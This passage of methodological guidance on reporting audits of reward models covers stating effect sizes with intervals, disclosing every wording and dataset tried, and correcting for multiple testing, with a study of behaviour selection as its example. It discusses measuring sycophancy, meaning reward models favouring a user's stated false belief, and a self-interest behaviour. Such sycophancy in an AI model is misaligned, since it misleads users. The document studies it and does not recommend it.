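The headline should state the quantity, the population and the uncertainty together. An auditor could write, for example, "Across 784 factual questions, when a user hesitantly stated a false belief, the score of the false answer rose by 0.17 points relative to an equally long correction (95% interval 0.03 to 0.31)." Readers need these details to check the claim or compare it with another audit, and "The model is sycophantic" omits them.

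The rest of the publication should include:

- the exact version of the reward model, and all the prompts, answers and scores
- the average gap with and without the belief, as well as the difference between them
- the number of questions as well as the number of answers, and how the standard error accounts for answers to the same question
- separate results for each wording and each source of questions
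- the labelling error rate from the human sample, and the result of every check with a known answer, including the ones that failed
- the original plan and every departure from it, with the reason
- every attribute, wording, dataset and reward model the auditor tried, including those that the main results leave out

Readers need to know whether the auditor had seen the scores for each hypothesis before dropping it. Dropping a wording because it is ungrammatical is harmless if nobody has scored it yet. If the auditor drops a wording after seeing a disappointing effect, that wording still counts towards the correction for multiple testing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's procedure or Benjamini–Hochberg to every comparison it runs, so the user cannot shrink the correction by reporting only some of them.

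Kaplan's study began with seven types of behaviour and kept the two that changed most clearly in a preliminary run. Kaplan disclosed this, wrote new questions for both, and based the main results only on those questions. For self-interest, the fall was about 18 percentage points in the preliminary run and 12 on the new questions.
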